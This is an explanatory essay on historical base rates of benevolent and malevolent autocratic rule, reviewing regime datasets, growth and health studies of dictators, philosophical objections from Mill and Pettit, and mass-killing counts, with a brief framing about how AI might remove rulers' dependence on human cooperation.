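# How often concentrated rule has been benevolent or malevolent, and what advanced AI would change

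## What counts as concentrated, benevolent and malevolent rule

Concentrated rule is government in which one person or a small group decides and nobody else can reliably stop or remove them. Emperors, kings, military juntas and party chairmen have all held power of this kind. Some of their subjects lived through long peace and rising incomes, others through famine or terror. Historians, economists and political scientists have tried to count these cases and explain the difference. Their work bears on how one person or a small group would be likely to use overwhelming power if they gained it. Progress in artificial intelligence has made that question more pressing, because machines might one day do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation rulers have needed until now.

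The obvious way to estimate how often concentrated rule has been benevolent or malevolent is to compute a base rate, the share of past cases in a defined group (the reference class) that had a given outcome. This requires first deciding what counts as a case and what it means for a ruler to have treated people well, and much of the disagreement about the historical record starts with those two choices.

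Rule can be benevolent in motive or in outcome. It is benevolent in motive if the ruler aims at the good of the people he rules, even when he gains nothing from it. It is benevolent in outcome if it leaves them better off than some stated baseline, whatever the ruler wanted. Rule is malevolent if it gravely harms them, whether the ruler sought the harm, accepted it for the sake of another goal, or caused it by mistake. Plenty of rule is neither, such as the reign of a lazy king under whom little changes.

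A ruler's motives and the outcomes of their rule can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. Solon, to whom the Athenians gave extraordinary powers in the sixth century BC, is the traditional example of a ruler who meant well and did well. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania wanted to bring schools and clinics to scattered farmers, but in the 1970s his government forced millions of them into planned villages, often brutally, and farming suffered. Augustus killed opponents to gain sole power in Rome, then gave the empire decades of internal peace. Francisco Macías Nguema, the first president of Equatorial Guinea, ruled for his own power and safety, and a large part of the population died or fled abroad.

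Nearly all the counting is based on outcomes because we can't directly observe a dead ruler's motives. Motives still matter for prediction, though. A king who keeps his peasants fed because he needs their taxes may stop when he no longer needs them, so his good record is little evidence of how a ruler who never needed his people would treat them.

### How scholars code rulers and regimes

Four data projects supply most of the raw material. The oldest is Polity, whose first series dates from the mid-1970s and whose formulas the political scientist Ted Gurr designed. As the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* explains, coders read histories and news sources and grade each state on how its chief executive reaches office, how far others can restrain that executive, and how freely people compete for political influence. The grades feed two scales from 0 to 10, one for democracy and one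 for autocracy, and the combined score is the first minus the second:

POLITY = DEMOC − AUTOC

A hereditary monarch who rules without restraint and crushes all opposition gets 10 autocracy points: 2 because no election chooses him, 1 because only an heir can succeed him, 3 for unlimited authority, 2 for restricting participation and 2 for repressing competition. He gets no democracy points, so his country scores −10, on a scale where the best democracies score +10.

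The executive constraints component, which runs from 1 to 7, comes closest to measuring concentrated rule. A ruler gets the lowest grade, "unlimited authority", when he faces no regular limits. For example, he may govern by decree, summon and dismiss the legislature as he pleases, or be able to sack most members of any body that might hold him to account. The threat of a coup or an assassination does not count as a regular limit, so a ruler with the lowest grade may still fear one.

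These are judgements, and coders differ. When the Polity IV Project compared two rounds of coding for 148 countries, the overall scores matched exactly in 74 and were within two points in 131. In the other 17 they differed by more, although no one found evidence that the regime had really changed. Coders disagreed most often about executive constraints, the component that matters most for unchecked power.

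Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses those ratings to sort countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. Electoral democracies meet that standard, and liberal democracies also protect civil liberties and have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive. By this classification, 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, with 46% in electoral autocracies and 28% in closed ones.

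Not all of the 74% of people who live in autocracies live under concentrated rule. An autocracy is any state whose rulers do not owe their position to free and fair competitive elections, and some autocrats face real opposition from parties, judges or generals. Indonesia and Mexico count as electoral autocracies, but they are so close to the line that Nord and colleagues mark them as possible democracies. Given such doubtful cases, the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, with 92 as the best estimate.

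The projects sometimes contradict each other. Since January 2025, the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, has scored the United States 0, with "unlimited" executive authority, and no longer considers it a democracy. Nord and colleagues also record a steep decline in 2025, but they moved the country down only one step, from liberal to electoral democracy. The Center lost its US government funding in 2020 and has posted full data only through 2018, so its recent US score comes from notes it still publishes on the country.

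Polity scores and V-Dem types don't show whether power lies with one person or with a party, so researchers usually turn to *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) for this distinction. The paper identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who has a say in policy. A regime counts as autocratic if, for example, the executive took power other than through reasonably fair, competitive elections in which at least a tenth of the population could vote, or if an elected government later restricted competition. The paper then classifies regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services: a ruling party, a royal family, the officer corps as a body, or a narrower circle around one individual.

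That last type is personalist autocracy. Coders look for outward signs of it, such as who commands the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers jailed or killed. A general counts as a personalist ruler if nobody can restrain him, and as the head of a military regime if his fellow officers can. An autocracy is institutionalised when a party, a military body or a legislature constrains the ruler. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist dictatorships usually score as slightly more democratic on the Polity scale than monarchies and dominant-party states do. A researcher who used the lowest Polity scores to identify one-man rule would therefore include many monarchies and party-led regimes and miss some personalist dictatorships.

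The fourth project follows individual leaders. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, lists the effective leader of each independent state, in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, with how each one gained and lost office and what happened to them in the year afterwards. The list includes Rafael Trujillo between 1938 and 1942, for example, because he ran the Dominican Republic even though he did not formally hold the presidency. The University of Rochester's *Archigos* page offers a later version that runs to the end of 2015, and peacesciencer's *Archigos* file, a copy for users of the statistical language R, gives 3,409 records for it. The data set includes elected prime ministers as well as tyrants, so anyone studying concentrated rule has to combine it with one of the others.

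None of these projects rates how well people lived overall under each regime, though V-Dem's experts do rate some abuses, including torture. To judge whether a regime was benevolent or malevolent, researchers have to combine these data with separate figures on growth, health or killing.

### How the unit changes the base rate

Take an invented example in which the joining has gone perfectly and we know the truth about ten rulers. Nine are mild, and each governs 5 million people for 10 years. The tenth is a murderer who governs 500 million people for 20 years. How common is malevolent rule?

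| What one counts | Under mild rulers | Under the murderous ruler | Malevolent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Years of rule | 90 | 20 | about 18% |
| Subject-years | 450 million | 10 billion | about 96% |

A subject-year is one person living under a ruler for one year. The nine mild rulers each had 5 million subjects for 10 years, which makes 450 million subject-years in total. The murderer had 500 million subjects for 20 years, which makes 10 billion. Each row uses the same facts, so someone could accurately reassure an audience that nine in ten autocrats were harmless, or alarm it by reporting that 96% of subject-years under autocracy were lived under a murderer.

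The right unit depends on the question. Counting rulers is the natural way to guess how the next person to seize power will behave, if all we know is that he resembles the last ten, while subject-years better reflect the experience of a typical subject. But the 96% depends entirely on one man. If he had died in childhood and nobody like him had taken his place, the figure would be zero, so it is a weak guide to how anyone else would behave. The example also gives no reason to think that ruling 500 million people made him cruel. And a subject-year under a murderous ruler is not a year of suffering for every subject, since many people may live through his reign unharmed.

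Real data show a milder form of the same effect. Of the 179 states that Nord and colleagues classify, 92 (51%) are autocracies, but 74% of people live in them. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. With this weighting, one large country can move the total. Our World in Data, using the same classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India alone, which was reclassified from democracy to autocracy in that period, has 1.4 billion people.

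Even without weighting by population, one can count spells of autocracy, regimes or rulers. Between 1925 and 2010 Iran had a single unbroken spell of autocracy, but Geddes and colleagues divide it into two regimes, the monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979, each with two rulers, so Iran counts as one case, two or four. Counting rulers also gives those who had little time to do good or harm the same weight as those who ruled for decades. In the data of Goemans and colleagues, which include democracies, the median leader lasted about two years and the mean was just over four, because a minority stayed for decades.

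### Better off than what?

Judging whether people are "better off" under a ruler requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. For example, a general might overthrow a president under whom child mortality was falling by 1% a year. Under the general it falls by 2% a year, while in neighbouring countries it falls by 3%. The general has saved children's lives if the comparison is with his predecessor, but lost them if it is with the neighbours.

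Comparing a ruler with his predecessor keeps geography and culture roughly constant, but it makes anyone who takes over at a bad moment look too good. Coups often follow a crisis, and most crises pass, so a new ruler may get credit for a recovery he did nothing to bring about. Comparing his country with similar ones helps to separate his effect from that of world prices or new vaccines, but people can disagree about which countries are similar. People usually care most about the comparison with democracy, which is the hardest to make. Democracies differ from autocracies in wealth and history as well as in how they choose leaders, and nobody can observe how the same country would have done in the same years under an elected government.

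The historical record is also skewed, because for most of history the evidence about rulers comes from people who had something to gain or avenge. The sixth-century historian Procopius praised the emperor Justinian in a book about his public buildings and described him as a demon in human form in another book, which he kept secret. A scholar who had only one of these books would misclassify Justinian with some confidence. Fame also skews the sample, since people asked to name autocrats think of Nero or Marcus Aurelius and rarely of the hundreds of middling kings, who have to be included in an accurate base rate.

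The data also have gaps. Archigos starts in 1875 and the Geddes data in 1946. *Polity V Annual Time-Series, 1800-2018* (Marshall and Gurr 2020), the longest Polity series, leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people. The Polity IV Project acknowledges that sources are thin for some smaller European and Latin American states of the nineteenth century, and its predecessors left a few German states uncoded because they lacked adequate material in English. In the early 1990s, Polity's coders gave too much credit to new leaders' claims of liberalisation and later had to revise the scores. The gaps matter more because they are not random. A ruler who starves a province has strong reason to stop anyone from counting the dead, and such rulers tend to get rid of a free press and an honest census office early on.

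### Whether kind rule can still wrong people

All of this assumes that rule is good if the ruled do well under it. John Stuart Mill attacks that assumption in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He grants for the sake of argument that a good despot could provide just courts, light taxes and able officials, but points out that this is a lot to grant. The despot would have to be "all-seeing", correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, or else able to pick out the few subjects fit to supervise all the others.

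Mill objects to what happens to people when someone else makes every public decision for them. Few will train their minds for tasks they have no chance of performing, and a person with nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. A wise despot might see the danger and permit a free press and elected councils. But public opinion will eventually turn against something he does, and he must either give way and become a constitutional king or silence it and become a despot again. Until then, his subjects hold their freedom "on sufferance". In a country "at all advanced in civilisation", Mill thinks, a good despotism does more damage than a bad one because it saps people's thoughts, feelings and energies. His example is the mild rule of Augustus, which prepared the Romans for Tiberius. He makes an exception for a temporary dictator who, like Solon, uses his whole power to remove the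 obstacles to freedom.

Mill's argument is stronger than his evidence. He cites two emperors and contrasts free Greeks and Romans with stagnant "Oriental" peoples, a contrast few historians would now defend. He also writes that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine only create abuses, but he reports no count behind this ratio.

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, makes an objection in *Republicanism* (1997) that does not depend on what despotism does to people's characters. He argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if he never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still unfree, because the kindness could end tomorrow and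 the slave would have no recourse. Concentrated rule is domination in this sense almost by definition. If Pettit is right, a ruler can be benevolent in both motive and outcome and still wrong all of his subjects, and we don't need the historical record to know how often this happens.

Someone who judges government by welfare alone will reply that a power nobody uses hurts nobody. If people lie awake worrying about the king's moods, that worry counts because it makes their lives worse. The chance that he or his heir will turn cruel also counts, weighted by how likely it is. Once both are counted, what remains of Pettit's complaint is a wrong that no one feels, which seems an odd reason to prefer a self-governing people in a famine to a well-fed one under a decent king. Pettit's defenders can answer that having to stay in a master's favor is degrading even when it works. The welfarist will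 then ask whether the people concerned feel degraded, but by then the disagreement is no longer about history.

Mill's case is different because he was a utilitarian himself. His claim that a kind despot diminishes his subjects is about consequences, so a welfarist could accept it if it proved true. But this harm would not show up in figures for income or life expectancy, at least not for a long time. Researchers mostly have those figures, so finding that an autocrat made his people richer and healthier does little to settle whether Mill was right.

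## How often autocrats have made their people better off

Most attempts to count good autocrats use economic growth, because estimates of income per person cover more countries and go back further than other measures of how people lived. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) is one of the largest counts. It combines the Archigos list of leaders with Polity scores and historical income estimates from the Maddison dataset, and covers 1,268 leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. It classes a leader as an autocrat if the country's Polity score averaged less than 6 during his time in office. This cut-off is loose, so the 617 leaders classed as autocrats include some who faced real elections or a parliament with some power.

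Income per person grew by 1.1% a year under the average autocrat and by 2.0% under the average democratic leader. The autocrats' average could still include a group of brilliant autocrats among many bad ones, so Rizio and Skali also ranked all the leaders by growth and divided them into fifths.

| Growth while in office | Democratic leaders | Autocrats |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 90 (13.8%) | 164 (26.6%) |
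| Second fifth | 123 (18.9%) | 130 (21.1%) |
| Middle fifth | 147 (22.6%) | 107 (17.3%) |
| Fourth fifth | 152 (23.3%) | 102 (16.5%) |
| Fastest fifth | 139 (21.4%) | 114 (18.5%) |

If regime type made no difference, every share would be close to 20%. Autocrats are overrepresented among the slowest growers but only slightly underrepresented among the fastest. So booms under autocrats are not unusual, but stagnation and decline are considerably more common under them than under elected leaders.

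The table counts rulers. If it counted subject-years (one person ruled for one year) instead, autocracy would look better in the decades after 1980, almost entirely because more than a billion Chinese people grew richer under Deng Xiaoping and his successors.

### Separating rulers from luck

A country can grow quickly under a ruler who did nothing to help. To allow for this, Rizio and Skali ran a regression in which each autocrat has his own term:

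growth in a given year = baseline + effect of the ruler in power + noise

Rizio and Skali call a ruler growth-positive if his estimated effect is so far above zero that only 2.5% of rulers with no real effect would score as high by luck, and growth-negative if it is equally far below zero. Of the 661 autocrats in the regression, slightly more than in the table, about 22 (3.3%) were growth-positive and 45 (6.8%) were growth-negative. Luck alone would produce about 17 of each, so it could easily explain the five extra growth-positive rulers but could hardly explain the 28 extra growth-negative ones. They conclude that the evidence casts "serious doubt" on the idea of the benevolent autocrat.

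They tested whether this result held under other assumptions. They dropped rulers with short tenures, left out the first or last two years of each reign, and allowed nine years for a ruler's policies to take effect. They controlled for world commodity prices, growth in trading partners and colonial history. They also replaced growth with other outcomes. For years without a recession, for example, only 1.5% of autocrats did significantly better than the baseline and 13.9% did significantly worse. For government spending on education, the shares were 3.8% and 9.3%. The number of good autocrats did not significantly exceed what chance would produce, at the usual 5% level, in any of the 68 versions, but the number of bad autocrats did in nearly all of them.

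The paper gives too little attention to one of these versions. The loose cut-off mixes strongmen with the leaders of flawed democracies, and when Rizio and Skali looked only at full autocracies (Polity scores below −5), most of the asymmetry disappeared. Of those 277 rulers, 4.7% were growth-positive and 5.8% growth-negative, or about 13 against 16. The growth-positive share is only weakly distinguishable from chance, but the results for this group alone don't support the claim that bad autocrats are common and good ones are missing.

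The design also has two problems. The regression includes separate terms only for individual autocrats, so the baseline is in effect the average growth rate under democratic leaders. If autocracies grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the ruler, such as poverty, war or geography, the rulers' estimated effects will look worse than they are. The regression also treats growth as equally erratic everywhere, although it is roughly twice as erratic in autocracies. This makes chance results, both positive and negative, look significant too often.

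### Why 3.3% is not the share of good dictators

The 3.3% is the share of autocrats whose growth record was extreme enough to stand out from the noise. Most good rulers would not stand out, so the figure does not measure how many autocrats are good for the economy.

Suppose that growth in a country bounces around from year to year with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that a ruler holds office for ten years. The standard error of his average growth rate is then

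6 / √10 ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

and an effect has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant:

1.96 × 1.9 ≈ 3.7 percentage points a year.

So a ruler counts as growth-positive only if growth under him beats the baseline by about 3.7 points a year for a decade, which would leave his people more than 40% richer than they would otherwise have been. Even a ruler whose true effect is exactly 3.7 points has only a 50% chance of being detected, because luck is as likely to lower his measured growth as to raise it. The assumption of 6 points favors the test, because the standard deviation of yearly growth in autocracies was between 6.4 and 7.5 points in the data that *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) draws from three sources.

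If a ruler adds one percentage point a year to growth, after ten years his people are about 10% richer because of him, which most of them would consider a good record. The test would detect such a ruler about 8% of the time. If all 661 autocrats had been this good and had ruled for ten years each, it would have found about 50 of them. Such a ruler would have to stay in office for almost 140 years for his expected result to reach the test's threshold.

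Rizio and Skali's figure rules out the possibility that nearly every autocrat adds a point a year to growth, because they would then have found about 50 growth-positive rulers instead of 22. But if a quarter of autocrats added a point and the rest made no difference, the expected share would be about 3.8%, which is indistinguishable from the 3.3% they found in a sample of this size. The true share of autocrats who moderately improved growth could therefore be several times larger than the published figure, or close to zero. The 6.8% figure likewise misses most of the rulers who did moderate harm.

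Kind and self-interested rulers can both raise growth, so growth also can't be used to tell them apart. Rizio and Skali acknowledge this and argue that their count is therefore an upper bound on benevolence, since it includes rulers of both kinds. The count would be an upper bound if their test detected every ruler who raised growth, but it detects few of them.

### Did growth change when the ruler arrived?

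Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after their standout autocrats took power. They first subtracted each country's average growth rate and the worldwide average for each year. Then they fitted one curve to the five or ten years before the ruler took office and another to the years after, and measured the jump between the curves at the moment he took office. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that everything else that affects growth changes smoothly at that moment, which is doubtful if the ruler arrived by a coup or at the end of a war.

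Growth fell by 7 to 10 points when growth-negative rulers took over, and the fall was significant in all but one of the twelve versions. Growth did not change significantly when growth-positive rulers took over, so Rizio and Skali infer that these rulers were largely "riding the wave" of earlier success.

Their own estimates don't support so strong a reading. In every version, annual growth rose by 3 to 6 percentage points when a growth-positive ruler arrived, which would be a huge improvement if real. But the standard errors are about 3 to 5 points, so the rise could be noise. Rizio and Skali calculate that the test had a better than 96% chance of detecting a real effect. That is hard to reconcile with standard errors this large, because the test would usually miss a true rise of 5 points. The fall under growth-negative rulers is better established, but Rizio and Skali chose these rulers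 because growth was terrible while they were in office, so part of the contrast with earlier years comes from that selection.

### Do individual rulers matter at all?

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken separated the effects of rulers from those of circumstances by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents. The timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with the economy, so if growth shifts afterwards, the change of leader is a plausible cause. Growth did shift, and the effect was significant for autocrats but not for democratic leaders.

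The method shows that leaders affect growth, but not whether they tend to raise or lower it. Jones and Olken estimated that leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points a year, and they assumed a bell curve centred on zero. If so, about a quarter of leaders raise growth by more than one point a year compared with the typical leader, and another quarter lower it by as much. The even split between good and bad leaders follows from the assumed curve. These shares are much larger than Rizio and Skali's because they describe the estimated spread of all leaders' effects, including those too uncertain to identify individually.

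Their result about autocrats is also fragile. Deaths in office are rare, and the study included only 22 democratic leaders, so it could have missed an effect among them. Easterly and Pennings report that other economists repeated the analysis with the next edition of the same income data and found the reverse, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. According to Rizio and Skali, William Easterly's earlier working paper, *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), found that the quality of leaders varies less in autocracies than in democracies, so autocrats are responsible for neither economic miracles nor economic disasters.

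Easterly later worked with Steven Pennings of the World Bank on the harder problem of saying which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that economists use to grade schoolteachers. If a class gets high marks, the teacher may be good, the school may be good, or the pupils may have had a lucky day. The method discounts the marks for each of these possibilities. Applied to a national leader, it becomes

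estimated effect = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

where both growth rates are measured relative to the region's average in the same years. The weight γ is closer to 1 when the record of the other leaders is a reliable guide to how the country does regardless of who runs it. The weight ψ pulls the estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when the leader's tenure was short or the country's growth was erratic.

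They tested this on simulated countries, where they had set each leader's true effect on growth. Judging a leader by average growth during his tenure gave a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were alike gave an error of 1.5 points, and the new method cut that to 1.3. When average growth was one point higher under one leader than under another, the true difference between them was on average less than a fifth of a point. So someone who praises a dictator because his country grew at 7% is relying on a measure that is less accurate than assuming all leaders are alike.

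Easterly and Pennings studied 650 real leaders since 1950 and could distinguish the effects of only about 45 from zero. The best was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, and the clearest failure was Raoul Cédras, a general whose coup in Haiti brought on crippling foreign sanctions. Khama is weak evidence for autocracy, since he won competitive elections. Easterly and Pennings count him as an autocrat because they classify countries by their average Polity score over the whole period and set a high bar for democracy.

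Leaders of autocracies were no more likely than those of established democracies to stand out in the growth data. Their true effects seemed to vary more, but growth in their countries was so erratic that the effects were harder to see. The 2017 draft found this wider variation among autocrats with one edition of the income figures, but equal variation in both groups with another. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings 2025), the published version, measures uncertainty more cautiously and reaches much the same conclusion, that few leaders can be identified as good or bad from growth data and that many of those few are surprises.

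These results conflict with Rizio and Skali's claim that autocrats matter and mostly for the worse. Much of the disagreement is about how to separate a ruler's effect from his country's. Rizio and Skali attribute to a ruler everything that happened in his time, while Easterly and Pennings first subtract part of what happened under his predecessors and successors. If a poor, landlocked state has stagnated under six dictators in a row, the first method may count six bad rulers, while the second attributes most of the stagnation to the country's circumstances. The first method is unfair to the rulers if the cause is the lack of a port, but the second understates their responsibility if the country's politics keep selecting bad men, as Easterly and Pennings admit.

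### Lee Kuan Yew and Mobutu

Singapore is the usual example of a country that did well under a dictator. Lee Kuan Yew led it for about thirty years, and it went from modest means to wealth. The usual counterexample is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997. Rizio and Skali chart income per person falling by about one unit on a natural-log scale during his rule. That is a loss of about 63%, although they describe it as a halving. Mobutu acquired a fortune of around $5 billion, and in 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use.

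A record like Mobutu's can show up in the statistics, because the decline was steep and lasted 32 years. Lee's is harder to interpret than it looks, because growth was also strong, though slower, under his successor, Goh Chok Tong. Easterly and Pennings point out that Singapore may have had two good leaders in a row, or it may have been a place that would have grown fast under almost anyone competent, in which case Lee was at best all right and Goh was rather poor. Data on Singapore alone can't settle this, because one man was in charge for so much of its history. Hong Kong gives some support to the second explanation, since it became rich in the same decades under little-known British governors.

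Lee and Mobutu also ran different kinds of regime, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a dictator's character. Lee governed through a disciplined ruling party, with a working legal system and regular elections that his party always won. Mobutu replaced officials at will and jailed whoever he liked. Lee is usually cited as proof that unchecked power can work, but he was more constrained than Mobutu, who is cited as proof that it can't.

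### One-man rule against party rule

Economists have mostly compared autocracies as a group with democracies. In the best-known recent study, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. Changes of regime often follow a slump, so their regression controls for each country's income in the previous four years.

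In their working paper *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised January 2026), Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu extended that method to distinguish institutionalised autocracies, like Lee's, from personalist ones, like Mobutu's. They first compared yearly growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. It averaged 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. Growth varied much more from case to case in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

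Personalist regimes could be poor performers because they arise in troubled countries, and the raw averages can't exclude that. So Blattman and colleagues estimated

y = a·A + p·P + (income in the past four years) + (country effect) + (year effect) + noise

where y is the logarithm of income per person, A is 1 if the country is an autocracy in that year and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 if that autocracy is personalist. The coefficient a then gives the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and p gives the extra cost or benefit of personalism. The country effect absorbs whatever is permanent about a place, such as its geography, so the estimates rest on countries that changed from one kind of rule to another. They show cause and effect only if nothing else that moved income happened to coincide with those changes, once past income is taken into account.

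The results depend heavily on which list of autocracies researchers use. Blattman and colleagues first repeated the simple comparison of autocracy with democracy using eight lists. With five of them, they found a statistically significant loss of income, of between 0.5% and 0.8% in the first year after a country became autocratic. With the other three (Geddes, Polity and V-Dem), they found no effect distinguishable from zero. The results differ partly because some lists leave out small countries or have gaps for large ones. The loss also shrank when they excluded regimes that mix autocratic and democratic features.

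They then tried seven combinations of an autocracy list and a measure of personalism. In three, personalist regimes did significantly worse than institutionalised ones, by about 0.9% to 1.1% of income in the first year. Two of those three use the same measure of personalism, which tracks things like how many offices the ruler holds, whether his relatives hold office, and whether the party or the army can restrain him. The third counts the branches of government that can block a policy change. With the Geddes categories, the loss was 0.6% and not significant, although it was usually significant with other editions of the income data. The other three combinations showed small, insignificant differences in the opposite direction.

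Blattman and colleagues emphasise a pattern across all seven. Institutionalised autocracies never grew significantly more slowly than democracies, and wherever autocracy reduced growth, it did so in personalist regimes. This is some evidence that one-man rule is worse for growth than rule by a party or a junta, but it would be more convincing if the measures identified the same regimes as personalist. Correlations between the measures among autocracies are only 0.12 to 0.46, and the measures differ even on a case as prominent as Mao's China.

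Blattman and colleagues looked for the sources of the penalty where they found one. They found lower private investment and productivity in personalist regimes than in institutionalised ones when they used the measure based on the ruler's offices and restraints. When they used the count of branches that can block policy, they instead found weaker public services, with fewer children in school. Both patterns fit the idea that a ruler who depends on few people has less reason to protect investors or provide for everyone else.

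### Doctored figures and health

All of these studies rely on income figures that autocrats helped produce. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared such figures with satellite images of light at night, which usually increases as places grow richer and can't easily be faked. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by roughly a third. If that held for Rizio and Skali's rulers, the average of 1.1% would really be about 0.8%. However, his satellite data start only in the 1990s, so most of the period since 1858 can't be checked this way. Blattman and colleagues considered whether personalist regimes might instead appear poor because they understate their income, and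 found no consistent evidence of it.

Health is closer to what people mean by being better off, and in poor countries much of the evidence on child deaths comes from household surveys, which are harder for a ruler to alter. Blattman and colleagues applied their method to child mortality and found it higher under personalist autocracy than under democracy. The difference was only about 0.2% in the first year after a change of regime, but small yearly differences add up if the regime lasts. Whether personalist regimes were also worse than institutionalised ones depended on the measure, as it did with growth. Rizio and Skali examined government health spending and found no more generous autocrats than chance would produce. Miserly ones were more common than chance would predict, at 6.7%, but with only 120 rulers in that sample the excess was not quite significant.

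In a 2019 *Lancet* study of 170 countries from 1980 to 2016, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that adult life expectancy, excluding the effect of HIV, improved by about 3% on average in the ten years after a country became democratic. The link between democratic experience and lower mortality was especially clear for heart disease and road injuries, and for several causes of death it was stronger than the link with national income. Countries that become democratic also often change in other ways, so democracy may not account for all of the improvement. But foreign donors, who pay for many vaccines and much treatment of infectious disease in poor countries, spend little on heart disease or road safety, so deaths from those causes depend more on a country's own government.

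## How often autocrats have caused mass death

Average income and life expectancy can look respectable under a ruler who murders a minority of his subjects, so several teams of researchers have listed mass killings directly. Their totals differ widely because they disagree about how many people must die, who must kill them and what the killers must intend for an event to count.

### Counting mass killings

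*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) lists 201 episodes of targeted mass killing between 1946 and 2017. An episode begins when an organised armed force, either government or rebel, deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a year, singles out a political, ethnic or religious group, and intends to destroy that group or make its members fear for its survival. The death threshold is low so that researchers can also study campaigns that outsiders stopped early. In 85 of the episodes, at least 1,000 people died and the killers either announced their aim or prepared for it systematically. Butcher and colleagues suggest treating these 85 as genocides or politicides (mass killings of a group for its politics).

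Most statistical work on genocide uses an older list from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. Its coders look for a sustained policy of destroying a group "in whole or part". In practice, they infer this intent when violence against the group lasts more than six months and kills a substantial portion of it. They found 44 cases between 1955 and 2017, while Butcher and colleagues found 72 in the same years with their stricter test. The two teams also disagree about particular wars. For example, the Task Force counts all of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as a genocide, but Butcher and colleagues found evidence of killing aimed at a specific group only in two massacres in 1965.

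The political scientists Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino published a list of state-sponsored mass killings in 2008. They included any episode in which agents of the state deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a discrete group, whether or not the state intended to destroy that group. The list includes long campaigns of repression, such as one in Iran that they date from 1979 to 2010. Their definition might also cover January 2026, when Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during protests, according to FlaglerLive's *Atrocities Are Not Limited to Autocratic Countries*. The same killings could fall outside the definition used by Butcher and colleagues if the security forces only wanted to clear the streets.

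*How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) counts 43 atrocities since 1945 that each killed at least 50,000 civilians. Under the definition in Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*, an atrocity starts in the first year with more than 5,000 civilian deaths and ends when two years in a row fall below that level. The killers achieved their goals in 37% of cases, changed strategy in another 37%, and lost power to a military opponent in the remaining 26%. Only four of the atrocities ended mainly because of armed foreign intervention.

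| List | Who did the killing | Minimum deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butcher and colleagues, all episodes | Governments or rebels | 25 in a year | 201 (1946–2017) |
| Butcher and colleagues, stricter test | Governments or rebels | 1,000 in total | 85 (1946–2017) |
| Political Instability Task Force | Governments, or either side in a civil war | A substantial portion of the group | 44 (1955–2017) |
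| Conley and Hazlett | Governments or rebels | 50,000 in total | 43 (since 1945) |

### Killing under autocracies and democracies

*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) covers 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries, going back to 1820, and matches them with income estimates and Polity's 0-to-10 democracy scores. It groups the data by country-decade, meaning one country in one decade, and divides the country-decades into quarters by democracy score and by income. Adding up its figures across income levels gives the following shares.

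| Democracy score | Country-decades with a mass killing |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 19% |
| Second quarter | 19% |
| Third quarter | 22% |
| Highest quarter | 8% |

Half-democratic countries were thus no safer than outright autocracies. After allowing for income, Easterly and colleagues found a significantly lower risk only in countries that scored a perfect 10 for the whole decade, where a mass killing was about two-thirds less likely. The gap in deaths is far wider, with the most democratic quarter accounting for 0.1% of all the people killed. The true gap in frequency may also be wider than the table shows, because a dictator can keep a small massacre out of the historical record more easily than an elected government can.

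Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago showed in 2010 how much such results depend on which list of killings is used. They ran the same analysis for 1949 to 1987 on the Task Force's list of genocides and on a much broader list of killings by governments compiled by the political scientist R. J. Rummel. Autocracies, especially communist ones, were significantly more likely to begin mass killing in Rummel's data, but the difference was not significant in the genocide data.

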